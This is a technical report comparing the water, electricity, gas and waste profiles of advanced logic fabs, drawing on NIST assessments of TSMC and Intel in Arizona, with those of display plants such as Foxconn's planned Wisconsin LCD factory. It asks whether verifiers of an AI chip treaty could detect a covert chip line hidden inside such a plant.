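# Utility, chemical and exhaust profiles of logic fabs compared with display, solar and LED plants

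## What these factories take in and give out, and why verifiers would compare them

The factories that make processor chips, flat-panel displays, solar cells and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) look much alike from the road. Each is a large, mostly windowless building with filtered air inside, surrounded by a water treatment plant, a substation, cooling equipment and tanks of gas and acid. The factories are similar because all four products consist of thin films that machines lay down on a flat base, shape and clean. They differ in how much of each input they use, and in what proportions.

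Those proportions matter for a new kind of arms control. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI, and most of the proposals would control the specialised chips used to train AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains draft text for such a treaty. Under Article VI of the draft, an international technical body would monitor the plants that make AI chips, production would stop wherever monitoring proved infeasible, and the treaty's executive council could cap annual output. The technical body would also have to ensure that nobody set up an unmonitored supply chain.

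Inspectors can count what a declared plant makes, but somebody has to find an undeclared one first. A government that wanted to hide a chip line might put it inside a factory that already had the power lines, pure water and gas deliveries. Verifiers would therefore need to know whether anyone outside a display, solar or LED plant could tell that it also made processors. This report calls the factory around such a line the host plant, and uses "signature" to mean any measurable feature of a plant's inputs or outputs that helps to identify what it makes.

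### The products and the steps they share

A logic fab makes processors on silicon wafers, which are now mostly 300 millimetres across. A chip can have billions of transistors under a stack of metal wiring, and an advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of operations over two or three months. Engineers usually state a fab's size in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month.

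A display plant also makes transistors, but on glass, with at least one for each coloured dot of the screen. The transistors are thousands of nanometres across, and a basic liquid-crystal panel needs only about four to six patterned layers. A glass sheet in a Gen 10.5 plant measures about 2.94 by 3.37 metres, the area of 140 wafers.

Most solar cells are silicon wafers roughly 180 to 210 millimetres on a side. The factory roughens the surface in a chemical bath so that it reflects less light, adds impurities to create an electrical junction, coats the wafer with silicon nitride and prints metal contacts on it. The process takes about a dozen steps, and a single line can handle thousands of wafers an hour.

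LED production starts with a smaller wafer, often of sapphire. Metal-organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD) grows the light-emitting crystal on top. For blue and green light, the crystal is gallium nitride, made from a gallium compound and ammonia. For red, it is made of arsenic and phosphorus compounds. A few rounds of patterning then divide the wafer into thousands of diodes.

Four steps recur in these factories. In film deposition, heat or an electrical discharge splits a gas so that some of its atoms settle on the surface. Silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, deposits silicon, or silicon nitride when combined with ammonia. In patterning, a machine shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and a developer washes part of the coating away. Etching uses liquid acid or a reactive gas to remove the film where the coating is gone. Cleaning removes residues and particles,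 usually with acids or alkalis followed by a rinse.

A logic fab repeats this loop dozens of times on the same wafer. A display plant repeats it a handful of times and an LED plant a few times, while most solar plants skip the light-based patterning because they print their contacts. A logic fab therefore uses far more water, gas and electricity per square metre of product than the others. But the others make far more square metres, so a plant's total use can be about the same as a logic fab's.

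### Flows through a generic plant

Water arrives from a city main, a well or a sewage works that sells reclaimed water. The plant filters it, forces it through membranes and strips out the remaining ions to make ultrapure water (UPW), which contains almost no ions, particles or organic matter. Engineers check for ions by measuring the water's resistivity, which falls when dissolved ions carry current. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How Semiconductor Fabs Use Water*, advanced chipmaking needs a resistivity of about 18.2 megohm-centimetres, which is close to the maximum for water at room temperature, and organic matter below one part per billion.

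Ultrapure water (UPW) touches a wafer only once before it drains away. Plants sort their waste water at the machine because mixing it in one pipe would make it expensive to clean. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC sorts it into as many as 27 categories in its newer fab areas. Nearly clean rinse water can go back to the start of the UPW plant, while dirtier streams go to cooling towers and exhaust scrubbers, which tolerate more salt and organic matter. Gross water demand is all the water used for processes and cooling, including recycled water. Consumptive use is the part that does not return, and Semiconductor Engineering identifies evaporation from cooling towers as the largest loss.

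Electricity runs the production machines, their vacuum pumps, the fans that push air through filters day and night, and the chillers that hold the building at a steady temperature. Nearly all of it becomes heat, which chilled water carries out of the building to the cooling towers.

Cooling towers link a fab's water use to its power use. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so a tower that shed one megawatt by evaporation alone would lose about 0.4 kilograms a second, or 36 cubic metres a day. Real towers lose less because part of the heat warms the air, and the split depends on the weather. Semiconductor Engineering points out that a leading-edge fab in Phoenix loses a larger share of its water intake to evaporation than the same fab would in a humid coastal climate. Measuring evaporation therefore mostly provides a second, less precise estimate of the fab's electricity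 use.

Plants use bulk gases and specialty gases. Bulk gases, mainly nitrogen, arrive by pipeline or tanker or from an air-separation unit next door. Specialty gases are high-purity and reactive, such as silane, arsine and nitrogen trifluoride (NF3). Plants use fluorinated gases, including NF3, to etch films and clean the insides of deposition chambers. Only part of a specialty gas reacts as intended. Pumps draw the rest and the by-products into abatement equipment, which burns them, breaks them down in an electrical discharge or absorbs them before the exhaust leaves the plant.

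Abatement changes the material's form and how it leaves the plant. When a unit burns NF3 with fuel, most of the fluorine becomes hydrogen fluoride, which a water spray catches. The plant typically adds a calcium compound to that water, producing a calcium fluoride sludge that leaves by truck. An air sampler downwind would miss most of this fluorine, but weighing and testing the sludge would reveal it.

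Exhaust air travels in separate ducts. Acid exhaust goes to a scrubber, a tower in which sprayed liquid absorbs soluble gases. Alkaline exhaust, mostly ammonia, goes to a separate scrubber because ammonia and acid vapours react to form fine salt particles that foul the ductwork. Solvent vapours usually go to a burner. General exhaust is mainly warm air from equipment and leaves through the roof with little treatment.

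Even a good list of emissions can be mostly uninformative about what a factory makes. *Micron New York Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives figures for a site with two fabs for memory chips, not processors. The figures are 1,410 tons of carbon monoxide and 374 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with 92 tons for all hazardous air pollutants combined. Any site that burns a lot of gas emits carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while the chemicals that might point to chipmaking are among those emitted in small amounts.

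### Totals, ratios and visible releases

A single total for a plant, such as its electricity use, reflects both what the plant makes and how big it is. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked whether electricity records could expose a hidden data centre. They found that a steady load of 10 megawatts shows up in a utility's records, but smelters, fabs, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, so the size of the load does not identify the site. Daily water use has the same limitation.

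Dividing one flow by another takes out most of the effect of size, since a factory twice as large uses about twice the water and twice the power. Say that a host plant uses *h* litres of UPW per kilowatt-hour, that a logic line uses *l*, and that the line takes a share *s* of the site's electricity. The ratio for the whole site is then

*h* + *s*(*l* − *h*).

The logic line shifts the site's ratio by its share of the power times the difference between the two processes' ratios. For illustration, if the line took 5% of the power and needed twice as much UPW per kilowatt-hour as its host, the site's ratio would rise by 5%. An observer could notice this only by knowing the host's normal ratio to within less than 5%, and that ratio varies with product mix and equipment changes. The method works best with an input the host doesn't use, because the host's normal ratio for that input is zero and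 any amount is unusual.

Another difficulty is that the formula concerns what a plant uses, while outsiders mostly measure what it buys or releases. For water, these amounts differ because plants recycle. In figures that Semiconductor Engineering collected, ASE, a company that packages and tests chips, reports reclamation rates of about 70% at its Kaohsiung site and 37% in Singapore. If those rates mean the share of demand that recycled water covers, Kaohsiung takes in about 30 litres for every 100 it uses and Singapore takes in 63, a roughly twofold difference before accounting for what each site makes.

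Records of drinking-water sales can also mislead verifiers. UMC's Singapore fab drew 97.6% of its 2024 intake from reclaimed supply, so those records would show little of its water use. Phoenix expects the new chip plant in the north of the city to run its waste water through reverse osmosis, a fine membrane filter, before any of it reaches the sewer. Some operators design plants to discharge no liquid at all. River sampling would not detect these plants, but they still have to get rid of concentrated brine and extra heat.

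Abatement makes it harder to infer a plant's gas use from its emissions, just as recycling does for water, and the effect is often stronger. If two plants use the same amount of a gas, but one destroys 95% of it and the other 99%, the first releases five times as much. A stack measurement alone cannot distinguish heavy use with good abatement from light use with poor abatement.

The best-placed observers are therefore those near the inputs. A gas supplier's invoices and the meters on a UPW plant both closely reflect actual use. Trucks may be the next best source, since cylinders and sludge both travel by road. A loose precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at the gates of former missile plants weigh departing vehicles and in some cases X-ray them, according to Scher and colleagues. All of these methods require access or an informant, however, and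 a verifier who merely suspects a site may have neither.

### Hidden fabs in the AI verification literature

Writers on AI verification have spent much more effort on hidden data centres than on hidden fabs, largely because they think fabs are hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a small number of fabs produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. He says a manufacturing method that didn't need massive fabs would be an exception, but considers it unlikely in the near term. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outlined a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips and expected rival states to verify it "with ease" by watching for the construction of new fabs and confirming shutdowns from satellite images and electricity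 data. That seems right for a fab on its own site, where electricity use would collapse after a shutdown, but it is much less clear for a line inside a host plant that keeps running.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proposing detection from outside. Its summary lists remote sensing of "semiconductor manufacturing via visual and thermal signatures", but the method it describes is for detecting data centres by their cooling units and the heat from their processors. For fabs, it proposes inspections. An inspector could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the chip patterns. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, would show that the site could produce the most advanced chips. These are good tests, but they can be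 used only after someone has identified the building.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that building a covert chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They also consider tracking raw materials and components, which is their closest idea to a chemical signature, but doubt whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI for tracking them to make sense. They describe their feasibility ratings as quick, low-confidence estimates.

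Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such fabs are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. But their analysis starts from a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. As AI methods become more efficient, the threshold must fall, simpler chips in smaller numbers become worth making, and a covert fab becomes feasible. Even then, they expect the fab to be larger and easier to find than the data centres it would supply, and they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment to keep checks for covert fabs effective.

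All of these judgments rest on how hard it is to get the machines, skills and components, not on measurements of what a fab consumes or emits. The host-plant case weakens only part of that argument. A display maker already has the power, pure water, gas contracts and staff used to clean rooms, but it lacks lithography machines that can pattern advanced processors on 300-millimetre wafers. An export-control office might notice an order for those machines long before anyone noticed a change in the waste water.

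Verifiers in other fields use measurements from a distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes satellites that help find secret nuclear weapon facilities, and a worldwide sensor network that includes detectors of certain airborne particles from nuclear tests. The analogy with factory exhaust is loose because ammonia and fluoride, unlike fresh fission products, have a great many innocent sources.

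The AI papers offer little to start from for anyone who wanted to try it on a fab. Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten give water, power or chemical figures for fabs. Scher and Thiergart's entry on finding unregistered chip plants names satellites and human sources but gives no such figures either. The figures have to come from the industry's own permits and reports, national emission inventories, and people who have sampled the air and rivers near working plants.

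## Advanced logic: the TSMC and Intel fabs in Arizona

Some of the best public records of advanced logic fabs come from two sites in the Phoenix area. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, has finished two fab buildings in the north of the city and started on a third. Intel, an American chipmaker, has run fabs since the mid-1990s at its Ocotillo campus in the suburb of Chandler. Both companies applied for federal money to buy equipment, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to assess the environmental effects. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) and *Draft Environmental Assessment for Intel Ocotillo* (2024) list each fab's expected water, electricity and fuel use and describe its wastes.

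The figures are forecasts for full production. TSMC's come from a similar fab it runs in Tainan, Taiwan, and NIST describes them as conservative, so actual use may be lower.

The industry names each generation of its process, or node, after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The length no longer matches any particular part of the chip. TSMC's first Phoenix fab makes 4- and 5-nanometre chips, and NIST lists the second for 3 nanometres and the third for 2 nanometres and beyond. Intel's Fabs 52 and 62 are for its 18A process and later ones, and Intel plans to refit the older Fab 42 to make the same types of chip.

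### Water supplied, used and recycled

Published water-use figures for the three TSMC fabs range from about 4 to 17 million US gallons a day (a US gallon is 3.8 litres). Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025) gives a projected use of 16.4 million, of which the city would have to supply about 4.2 million. NIST's table lists 17.3 million as "City water demand". TSMC raised that total by 18%, from 14.6 million, five days after NIST posted the draft.

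The gap between 17.3 and 4.2 million depends on a 15-acre reclamation plant that TSMC's wastewater permit requires it to have running by June 2028. The plant will soften and filter waste water, use bacteria to break down the organic matter and concentrate the leftover brine. According to NIST, the three fabs would take in 17.3 million gallons a day and send 13.8 million to the sewer. The missing 3.5 million mostly evaporates. If the new plant returned 95% of the waste water, as NIST expects, the city would have to supply

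17.3 − (0.95 × 13.8) ≈ 4.2 million gallons a day,

which matches the figure in Axios. But TSMC has announced a recycling rate of 85% at first and 90% later. Those rates would leave the city supplying about 5.5 million and then 4.8 million gallons. The same problem affects the forecast for the first fab alone. Real Estate Daily News' *TSMC breaks ground on 15-acre water reclamation plant in north Phoenix* has its draw falling from 4.75 million gallons a day to under 1.2 million, which also takes a rate of about 95%.

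Even the 17.3 million gallons a day may exclude a lot of recycled water. TSMC already recycles 65% of its water in Phoenix and reuses it in chillers and air scrubbers, according to Orion Investment Real Estate's *Managing Arizona's most precious resource*. If that means recycled water meets 65% of all water use, and if NIST's forecast is already net of recycling, the fabs would use 100 gallons for every 35 that the city delivers, and their gross demand would be close to 50 million gallons a day.

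Intel's total of 14 million gallons a day for Fabs 42, 52 and 62 includes recycled water. NIST's percentages work out to 6.1 million gallons of drinking water from Chandler, 2.0 million of treated sewage from the city and 5.9 million that Intel recycles on site. Reclaimed water makes up 7.9 million gallons of the total, including the 2.0 million that the city delivers. This total is easily confused with a figure in an Intel fact sheet, more than 14.5 million gallons a day, which is the amount of water that Ocotillo's two reclamation plants treat.

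Intel needs more recycling than it had when NIST wrote. In 2023 its main reclamation plant returned about 1.9 million gallons a day, or 39% of the water that entered it. A second plant, run by the city, treats the salty water that Intel's purification membranes reject and returns another 1.1 million gallons a day. Together the two plants supplied the whole campus with about 3 million gallons a day, roughly half of what the three fabs alone would need from them.

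The table below, calculated from NIST's figures, counts only water that comes from outside.

| Fab | Outside water (million gallons a day) | Sewer discharge (million gallons a day) | Electricity (GWh a day) | Average load (MW) | Outside water per kWh (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC first fab | 4.75 | 3.8 | 2.85 | 119 | 6.3 |
| TSMC second fab | 5.7 | 4.6 | 2.85 | 119 | 7.6 |
| TSMC third fab | 6.8 | 5.5 | 2.85 | 119 | 9.1 |
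| Intel Fab 42 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 71 | 7.0 |
| Intel Fab 52 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 142 | 2.8 |
| Intel Fab 62 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 142 | 2.6 |

The ratio of water to power, shown in the last column, is a poor way to identify a logic line because these six fabs have no typical value. They range from 2.6 to 9.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. Recycling accounts for only part of the spread. With recycled water added back, Intel's Fab 42 uses 11.1 litres per kilowatt-hour and Fab 62 uses 4.9, although they are on the same campus and would make the same kinds of chip. The ratio of UPW to power might vary less, but measuring it requires a meter inside the plant.

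The fabs look more alike in how they use water. *Water Needs for Semiconductor Facilities* (Lozier, 2023) puts the water use of a typical large fab without recycling at 5 to 10 million gallons a day. About 76% goes to the production process, 11% to scrubbers and 9% to cooling towers. In the paper's worked example, 84% of the intake ends up in the sewer, compared with 80% for TSMC and about 78% for Intel's three fabs. The Arizona fabs lose slightly more water, as one would expect in a desert.

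### Electricity and heat

Each of the two projects would use about 8.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day. That is an average load of about 355 megawatts, or about 3,100 gigawatt-hours a year. Each would also burn natural gas, mainly in boilers and exhaust treatment, with an energy content equal to 10 to 15% of the electricity.

Supplying a site this large takes years of visible work. Ocotillo's existing 69-kilovolt lines could not carry the load, so the local utility built several miles of 230-kilovolt line and a dedicated substation, with capacity for about 630 megawatts. TSMC's agreement with Phoenix covered up to 11.4 million gallons of water a day, and the third fab would require a new or amended agreement. Editorji's *TSMC Arizona project yields profit amid water and labour challenges* reports that TSMC still named water and power as concerns for further growth. A small line inside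 a host plant might not need new power lines, a substation or a water agreement.

Most of the power goes to making chips rather than to running the building. TSMC's production line takes "the bulk" of it, according to AZ Big Media's *Here's how TSMC Arizona is committing to environmental stewardship*. A rough calculation for the first fab gives a similar picture:

- **Chillers:** A large chiller can move about six units of heat for each unit of electricity. If chillers had to remove all the heat from everything else, they would take one-seventh of the load, or 14%.
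- **UPW:** If each cubic metre of process water took 10 kilowatt-hours to purify and pump, the UPW plant would account for about 5%.
- **Everything else:** Around 80% would remain for the production machines, their vacuum pumps, the air-handling fans and compressed air.

Two suppliers are building plants at the west end of TSMC's site to provide bulk gases. Separating nitrogen from air takes a lot of electricity, which may appear on the suppliers' bills instead of TSMC's. An inspector who looked at only one company's account could miss it.

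Evaporation offers a possible cross-check on the power figures. Evaporating 36 cubic metres of water a day removes one megawatt of heat, so TSMC's daily losses of 3.5 million gallons (13,100 cubic metres) would remove 364 megawatts, very close to the average electrical load of 356 megawatts. The match is probably a coincidence, because the discharge forecast for every TSMC fab is exactly 80% of its intake, which looks like a planner's assumption. The same calculation for Intel's three fabs gives 185 megawatts, about half their electrical load.

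### Water and energy per wafer

Converting these totals to amounts per wafer requires the fab's capacity, and the public figure is ambiguous. Real Estate Daily News reports a target of about 20,000 wafer starts per month for "TSMC Arizona", which could mean one fab or the whole site. If it meant the whole site, the water for all three fabs would come to about 26,000 gallons per wafer. The same article cites a Semiconductor Industry Association range of 2,200 to 3,000 gallons of UPW per wafer, so the capacity figure more likely describes the first fab.

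On that reading, the first fab starts about 660 wafers a day, and each takes roughly 7,200 gallons (27 cubic metres) of city water and 4,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity. For comparison with products of other sizes, that is about 390 cubic metres of water and 61,000 kilowatt-hours per square metre of silicon. The new reclamation plant would cut city water use to about 1,800 gallons per wafer if it met the forecast, but the amount of water that touches each wafer would stay the same.

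These estimates could easily be too high. If 76% of the water goes to the process, as in Lozier's typical fab, each wafer accounts for about 5,500 gallons of process water, nearly twice the top of the industry range. Newer chips may need more rinsing than the wafers that range is based on, and membranes reject some of the water before it reaches a wafer. NIST's forecasts may be too high, or the fab may be able to make more than 20,000 wafers a month. A capacity of 30,000 would reduce the estimates to 4,800 gallons of total water and 2,900 kilowatt-hours per wafer. For a small covert line, the estimates could instead be too low, because fans and chillers have to run however few wafers pass through.

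Newer nodes should need more of everything because they have more patterned layers, but the Arizona forecasts are poor evidence of how much more. TSMC's forecast water demand rises by exactly 20% from the first fab to the second and again from the second to the third, while its forecast electricity demand doesn't rise at all. Both patterns look like assumptions that planners applied to the Tainan figures, since real demand is unlikely to be so regular. NIST also acknowledges having only preliminary data for the third fab's equipment.

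TSMC's own reporting is not much more help. *A Practitioner of Green Power*, part of its 2025 sustainability report, measures greenhouse gas emissions per "12-inch equivalent wafer mask layer". This unit counts a wafer once for each patterned layer, so a wafer with twice as many layers can have twice the emissions without changing the reported figure. Emissions per layer were 2% above their 2020 level, against a target of a 10% cut. If emissions per layer are roughly flat while the number of layers grows, emissions per wafer must be rising, and electricity per wafer probably is too. Chao's *TSMC's renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan's AI chip advantage at risk* urges the company to adopt electricity indicators for each node, which would also help verifiers.

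### Extreme ultraviolet scanners

The EUV scanner is the machine most closely associated with leading-edge logic. A laser hits droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma, which emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Each mirror absorbs part of the light and only a small fraction reaches the wafer, which is one reason the machine needs so much power.

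Design & Reuse, a trade site, puts the newest type of EUV scanner at about 1.4 megawatts, 20% more than the standard type, so a standard scanner would draw about 1.2 megawatts. As an illustration, if each wafer needed 15 EUV exposures and a scanner averaged 1,500 exposures a day, allowing for stoppages, a fab starting 660 wafers a day would need seven scanners. Together they would draw about 8 megawatts, or 7% of the load of TSMC's first fab. A verifier monitoring the fab's power line wouldn't be able to pick them out.

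EUV can also save energy elsewhere. Without it, a chipmaker has to build the finest patterns through several rounds of older deep ultraviolet exposure, each with its own deposition and etching. Chipmakers estimate that the newest scanners save 200 kilowatt-hours per wafer, about 5% of the 4,300 kilowatt-hours estimated above, by replacing three or four such steps, according to Design & Reuse. Higher power use is therefore weak evidence that a fab uses EUV, because a fab without it may use more electricity to make a similar chip.

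Hydrogen is a more distinctive input. The scanner runs low-pressure hydrogen past its mirrors because some of the tin from the plasma would otherwise settle on them and dim them. Reactive hydrogen combines with the tin to form a gas, which pumps remove, and the used hydrogen goes to a burner or a recovery unit. NIST lists hydrogen among the bulk gases that TSMC would store in Phoenix, but gives no quantity for it there. If each scanner used 500 litres a minute, it would use about 65 kilograms a day. Seven scanners would use about 450 kilograms a day, very roughly one truckload of compressed gas.

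Regular deliveries of that size would be odd at a factory with no other use for hydrogen. They would be much weaker evidence at an LED plant, where hydrogen carries other gases into the MOCVD reactors. The exhaust would not reveal the hydrogen use, because the burner turns hydrogen into water vapour, which nobody could distinguish from a cooling tower's plume.

A site without EUV scanners could still make advanced AI chips. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, on a 7-nanometre process that used only deep ultraviolet light. A government that could not buy EUV scanners would probably use the same method, which requires more etching and deposition on each wafer. The extra steps would use more process gases, including fluorinated ones, but an outsider could not easily distinguish that increase from the effect of making more chips of a simpler kind.

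### Copper wiring and polishing

Copper wiring leaves more varied waste than EUV does. Copper is hard to etch cleanly with a reactive gas, so chipmakers instead etch trenches into an insulating layer, line them with a barrier metal and dip the wafer in a copper solution. An electric current then plates copper into the trenches and over the rest of the surface.

The next step, chemical-mechanical polishing, grinds away the excess. A rotating pad presses on the wafer while a slurry of fine abrasive particles, often silica, flows between them. Oxidisers in the slurry soften the metal. Azoles, nitrogen-containing organic compounds such as benzotriazole, stick to the copper in the trenches and protect it from corrosion. The waste water contains abrasive, dissolved copper and azoles. Chipmakers repeat the sequence for each layer of wiring, and an advanced processor has more than a dozen layers.

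According to NIST, Intel's Ocotillo site has a separate plant for treating plating waste and azoles, and removes copper and cobalt from some streams before they reach that plant. Chipmakers use cobalt to line or cap the narrowest copper wires, and in some processes as the wire itself.

None of these substances is strong evidence on its own. Circuit-board factories also plate copper. Many large display panels have copper wiring, although display makers usually deposit it in a vacuum and etch it with liquid. Azoles are common corrosion inhibitors in cooling water, so a host plant might discharge them even if it does no polishing. The combination of copper, cobalt, azoles and fine abrasive is much harder to explain at a display, solar or LED plant. It would indicate advanced chipmaking but not logic specifically, because memory fabs also polish and plate.

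### What leaves through the stacks

Both sites send acid exhaust to scrubbers and solvent vapours to burners. The acids, including hydrogen fluoride and hydrogen chloride, come from wafer cleaning and etching, and the solvents come from light-sensitive coatings and wafer drying. Ammonia comes partly from cleaning baths. At Intel's Ocotillo site, a gas-fired unit oxidises ammonia removed from waste water. TSMC commits to destroying at least 90% of its fluorinated gases, while Intel's equipment destroys 97% on average, so TSMC could emit up to about three times as much as Intel for the same gas use.

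The county air permits look like a source of hard numbers, but they mostly reflect legal thresholds. TSMC's permit for its first two fabs sets these yearly limits:

- 90 tons each of volatile organic compounds, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide
- 63 tons of fine particles
- 22.5 tons of all hazardous air pollutants combined, and 9 tons of any one

Each limit is exactly 90% of the level at which a factory in the county would have become a "major source" and faced stricter rules. TSMC accepted the limits to stay below that level, and a solar plant seeking the same status could have identical limits. The pollutants named in the permit are somewhat more informative. They include hydrofluoric acid, hydrochloric acid and arsine, but also benzene and formaldehyde, which come from burning fuel.

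Intel's campus is already a major source of air pollution. To make room for Fabs 52 and 62, the county raised its annual cap on volatile organic compounds from 175 to 335 tons and its cap on nitrogen oxides from 198 to 352 tons. The cap on fluorides, the limit most specific to chipmaking, stayed at 24 tons because Intel didn't ask for more, even though each new fab would use twice as much electricity as Fab 42. A verifier would therefore need the test results and chemical inventories behind the permits, not just the caps.

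### What leaves in the water and by truck

Waste water reveals more about the process because operators have to build a separate treatment step for each kind of contamination. TSMC's first treatment plant has units for acids, ammonia, fluoride and tetramethylammonium hydroxide, a common alkaline developer, and another that recovers sulphuric acid for reuse. An inspector could learn a good deal from these units but couldn't identify a logic fab from them alone, because display plants use the same developer and solar plants produce plenty of acid and fluoride.

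The route each stream takes affects what a sampler could find. Intel neutralises most of its acidic waste water and sends it to the main reclamation plant, whose membranes and heat treatment remove many contaminants. Waste water from the plating and azole plant goes straight to the city sewer, so a sample from that pipe would be the best outside evidence of copper wiring at Ocotillo. The evidence would be weaker further downstream, where the waste water mixes with household sewage. Intel's three fabs would discharge 6.3 million gallons a day into two city treatment plants with a combined capacity of 45 million.

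The Phoenix sewer will become less useful once TSMC's reclamation plant opens. If the plant recycles 95% of the wastewater, discharge from the three fabs will fall from 13.8 million gallons a day to about 0.7 million. The salts and metals would leave in that smaller flow, or by truck as sludge and concentrated brine.

Both sites also use PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. NIST lists uses in patterning, etching, chamber cleaning, lubricants and cooling systems. The companies separate the waste they know contains PFAS and ship it to outside treatment plants, but some PFAS still enter other waste streams. Based on samples from a similar plant at another Intel site, NIST estimates that Intel's main reclamation plant removes more than 90% of the detectable PFAS that remain, leaving between a few parts per trillion and a few parts per billion. A laboratory can measure such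 levels, but PFAS also come from firefighting foam, coated fabrics and many other products, so matching the particular compounds to those in a chipmaker's coatings would be stronger evidence of a fab than the total PFAS level.

### What an older logic fab would lack

Most of this profile also fits a logic fab from the 1990s, which would have used the same main acids, ammonia, solvents and fluorinated gases and produced waste water containing fluoride. The presence of PFAS would not reliably show the fab's age, although the specific compounds might help. TSMC says it stopped using the long-chain compounds PFOA and PFOS after 2018 and aims to eliminate PFAS with more than four carbon atoms by 2030.

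Copper is a clearer dividing line, because chipmakers began replacing aluminium wiring with it in the late 1990s. A fab that still used aluminium would have no copper plating baths and no reason to put azoles in a polishing slurry. It might still discharge silica particles, because chipmakers were polishing insulating layers and tungsten contacts before they adopted copper. Cobalt would be absent from most fabs built before the 2010s. EUV scanners and their hydrogen supply did not enter volume production until around 2019.

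For an AI agreement, the hardest fabs to tell apart are those that use copper but not EUV. A fab making 28-nanometre chips for cars and appliances would have copper, azoles and abrasive in its waste water, much like a 7-nanometre fab making AI processors without EUV. Cobalt might distinguish the 7-nanometre fab if its process used it. Otherwise, the main difference is how many passes each wafer makes through the fab. To calculate that, a verifier would need both the plant's chemical use and its wafer count.

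## Flat-panel displays: the LCD plant Foxconn planned in Wisconsin

A display factory has the most in common with a logic fab of the three kinds of host plant, because it also builds transistors and metal wiring in patterned layers. Public accounts of what one large display factory would use are rare, but there is one for the plant Foxconn planned in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The Taiwanese manufacturer announced in 2017 that it would make liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels there on Gen 10.5 glass. The project needed air permits, water from Lake Michigan and a new high-voltage connection, and each application included figures that became public.

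Those figures describe a plant that does not exist, because Foxconn cut the plan to Gen 6, a class that uses sheets of about 1.5 by 1.85 metres, and did not build the factory as permitted. WEDC (2020), the state's economic development agency, found that Foxconn's affiliates had failed to carry out the Gen 10.5 project and could not claim tax credits for 2019. The air permit figures are legal limits, which a working plant would normally stay below, and the water and power figures are forecasts. Foxconn did, however, model the plant's water recycling on its factories in Taiwan and Japan, and it estimated some of the gas emissions from a similar plant in Asia.

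### The four permitted units

The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources (DNR) reviewed four air permits together as a single facility. Its fact sheet, *Draft Air Pollution Control Permits For AFE/SIO International Wisconsin, Inc*, describes what each unit would do.

The panel fab would have used glass, purified water, specialty gases, acids and solvents. Its permit also covered the purified water plant, the wastewater plant, and the chemical and gas stores. Nearly all the chemistry that distinguishes a display factory would have taken place in the panel fab.

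The module assembly plant would have added LED backlights, reflective films and metal frames to finished panels. Its emissions would have come from gas-fired equipment and from wiping parts clean, sometimes with a product like Endust, a household dusting spray. An observer could not tell it from any other television assembly plant.

The nitrogen plant would have separated air. Such plants compress air, remove moisture and carbon dioxide with an adsorbent, and cool the rest until it liquefies. A distillation column then splits the liquid into nitrogen, oxygen and argon, which boil at different temperatures. Panel makers use nitrogen to flush machines and keep air away from fresh films, and argon to knock metal atoms off a solid target and onto the glass.

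An air separation plant emits little except heat and occasional exhaust from generators and a backup vaporiser, which warms stored liquid nitrogen when the column stops. Its main purchase is electricity. At roughly 0.25 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of nitrogen, a plant making 40,000 cubic metres an hour would draw 10 megawatts. A hidden logic line also needs a lot of nitrogen, and a host plant with spare capacity in its own separation unit could supply it without ordering extra tankers.

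The energy facility would have supplied heating, cooling and process steam to the fab. It would also have included a substation with emergency generators. The campus's boilers would have had a combined capacity of more than 250 million British thermal units an hour, or 73 megawatts of heat, enough to put the site in a stricter class of air regulation.

### What the air permits allowed

The four units together could have emitted up to 275 tons of volatile organic compounds a year, 240 tons of carbon monoxide, 229 tons of nitrogen oxides, 52 tons of particulates and 4 tons of sulphur dioxide. These totals come from a permit analysis quoted in a blog post, The Political Environment's *Evers follows through on Foxconn air pollution permits' review* (2019). The state's response to public comments supports the particulate total. When a member of the public complained about 106 tons of particulates,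 Wright (2018), in *Hearing Summary and Response to Comments for AFE, Inc. and SIO International*, replied that this figure counted the finest particles twice. Halving it gives 53 tons, close to the 52 tons in the analysis.

State air staff expected the complex to raise Racine County's emissions of smog-forming pollutants by about 4%, according to the Associated Press (2018). That increase would have been easy to find in an emissions inventory, but it would not have shown that the plant made displays. Boilers produce most of the nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide at a site like this, and Intel's Arizona campus has higher caps than Foxconn's for nitrogen oxides and organic compounds.

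The organic compounds come more directly from manufacturing. Solvent evaporates from coating and cleaning machines into a very large flow of clean-room air, which makes the vapour too dilute to burn economically. The plant would have passed this air through zeolite, a porous mineral that traps the vapour, then used hot air to drive the vapour off in a much smaller stream and send it to burners. The permit required the burners to destroy at least 98% of the vapour.

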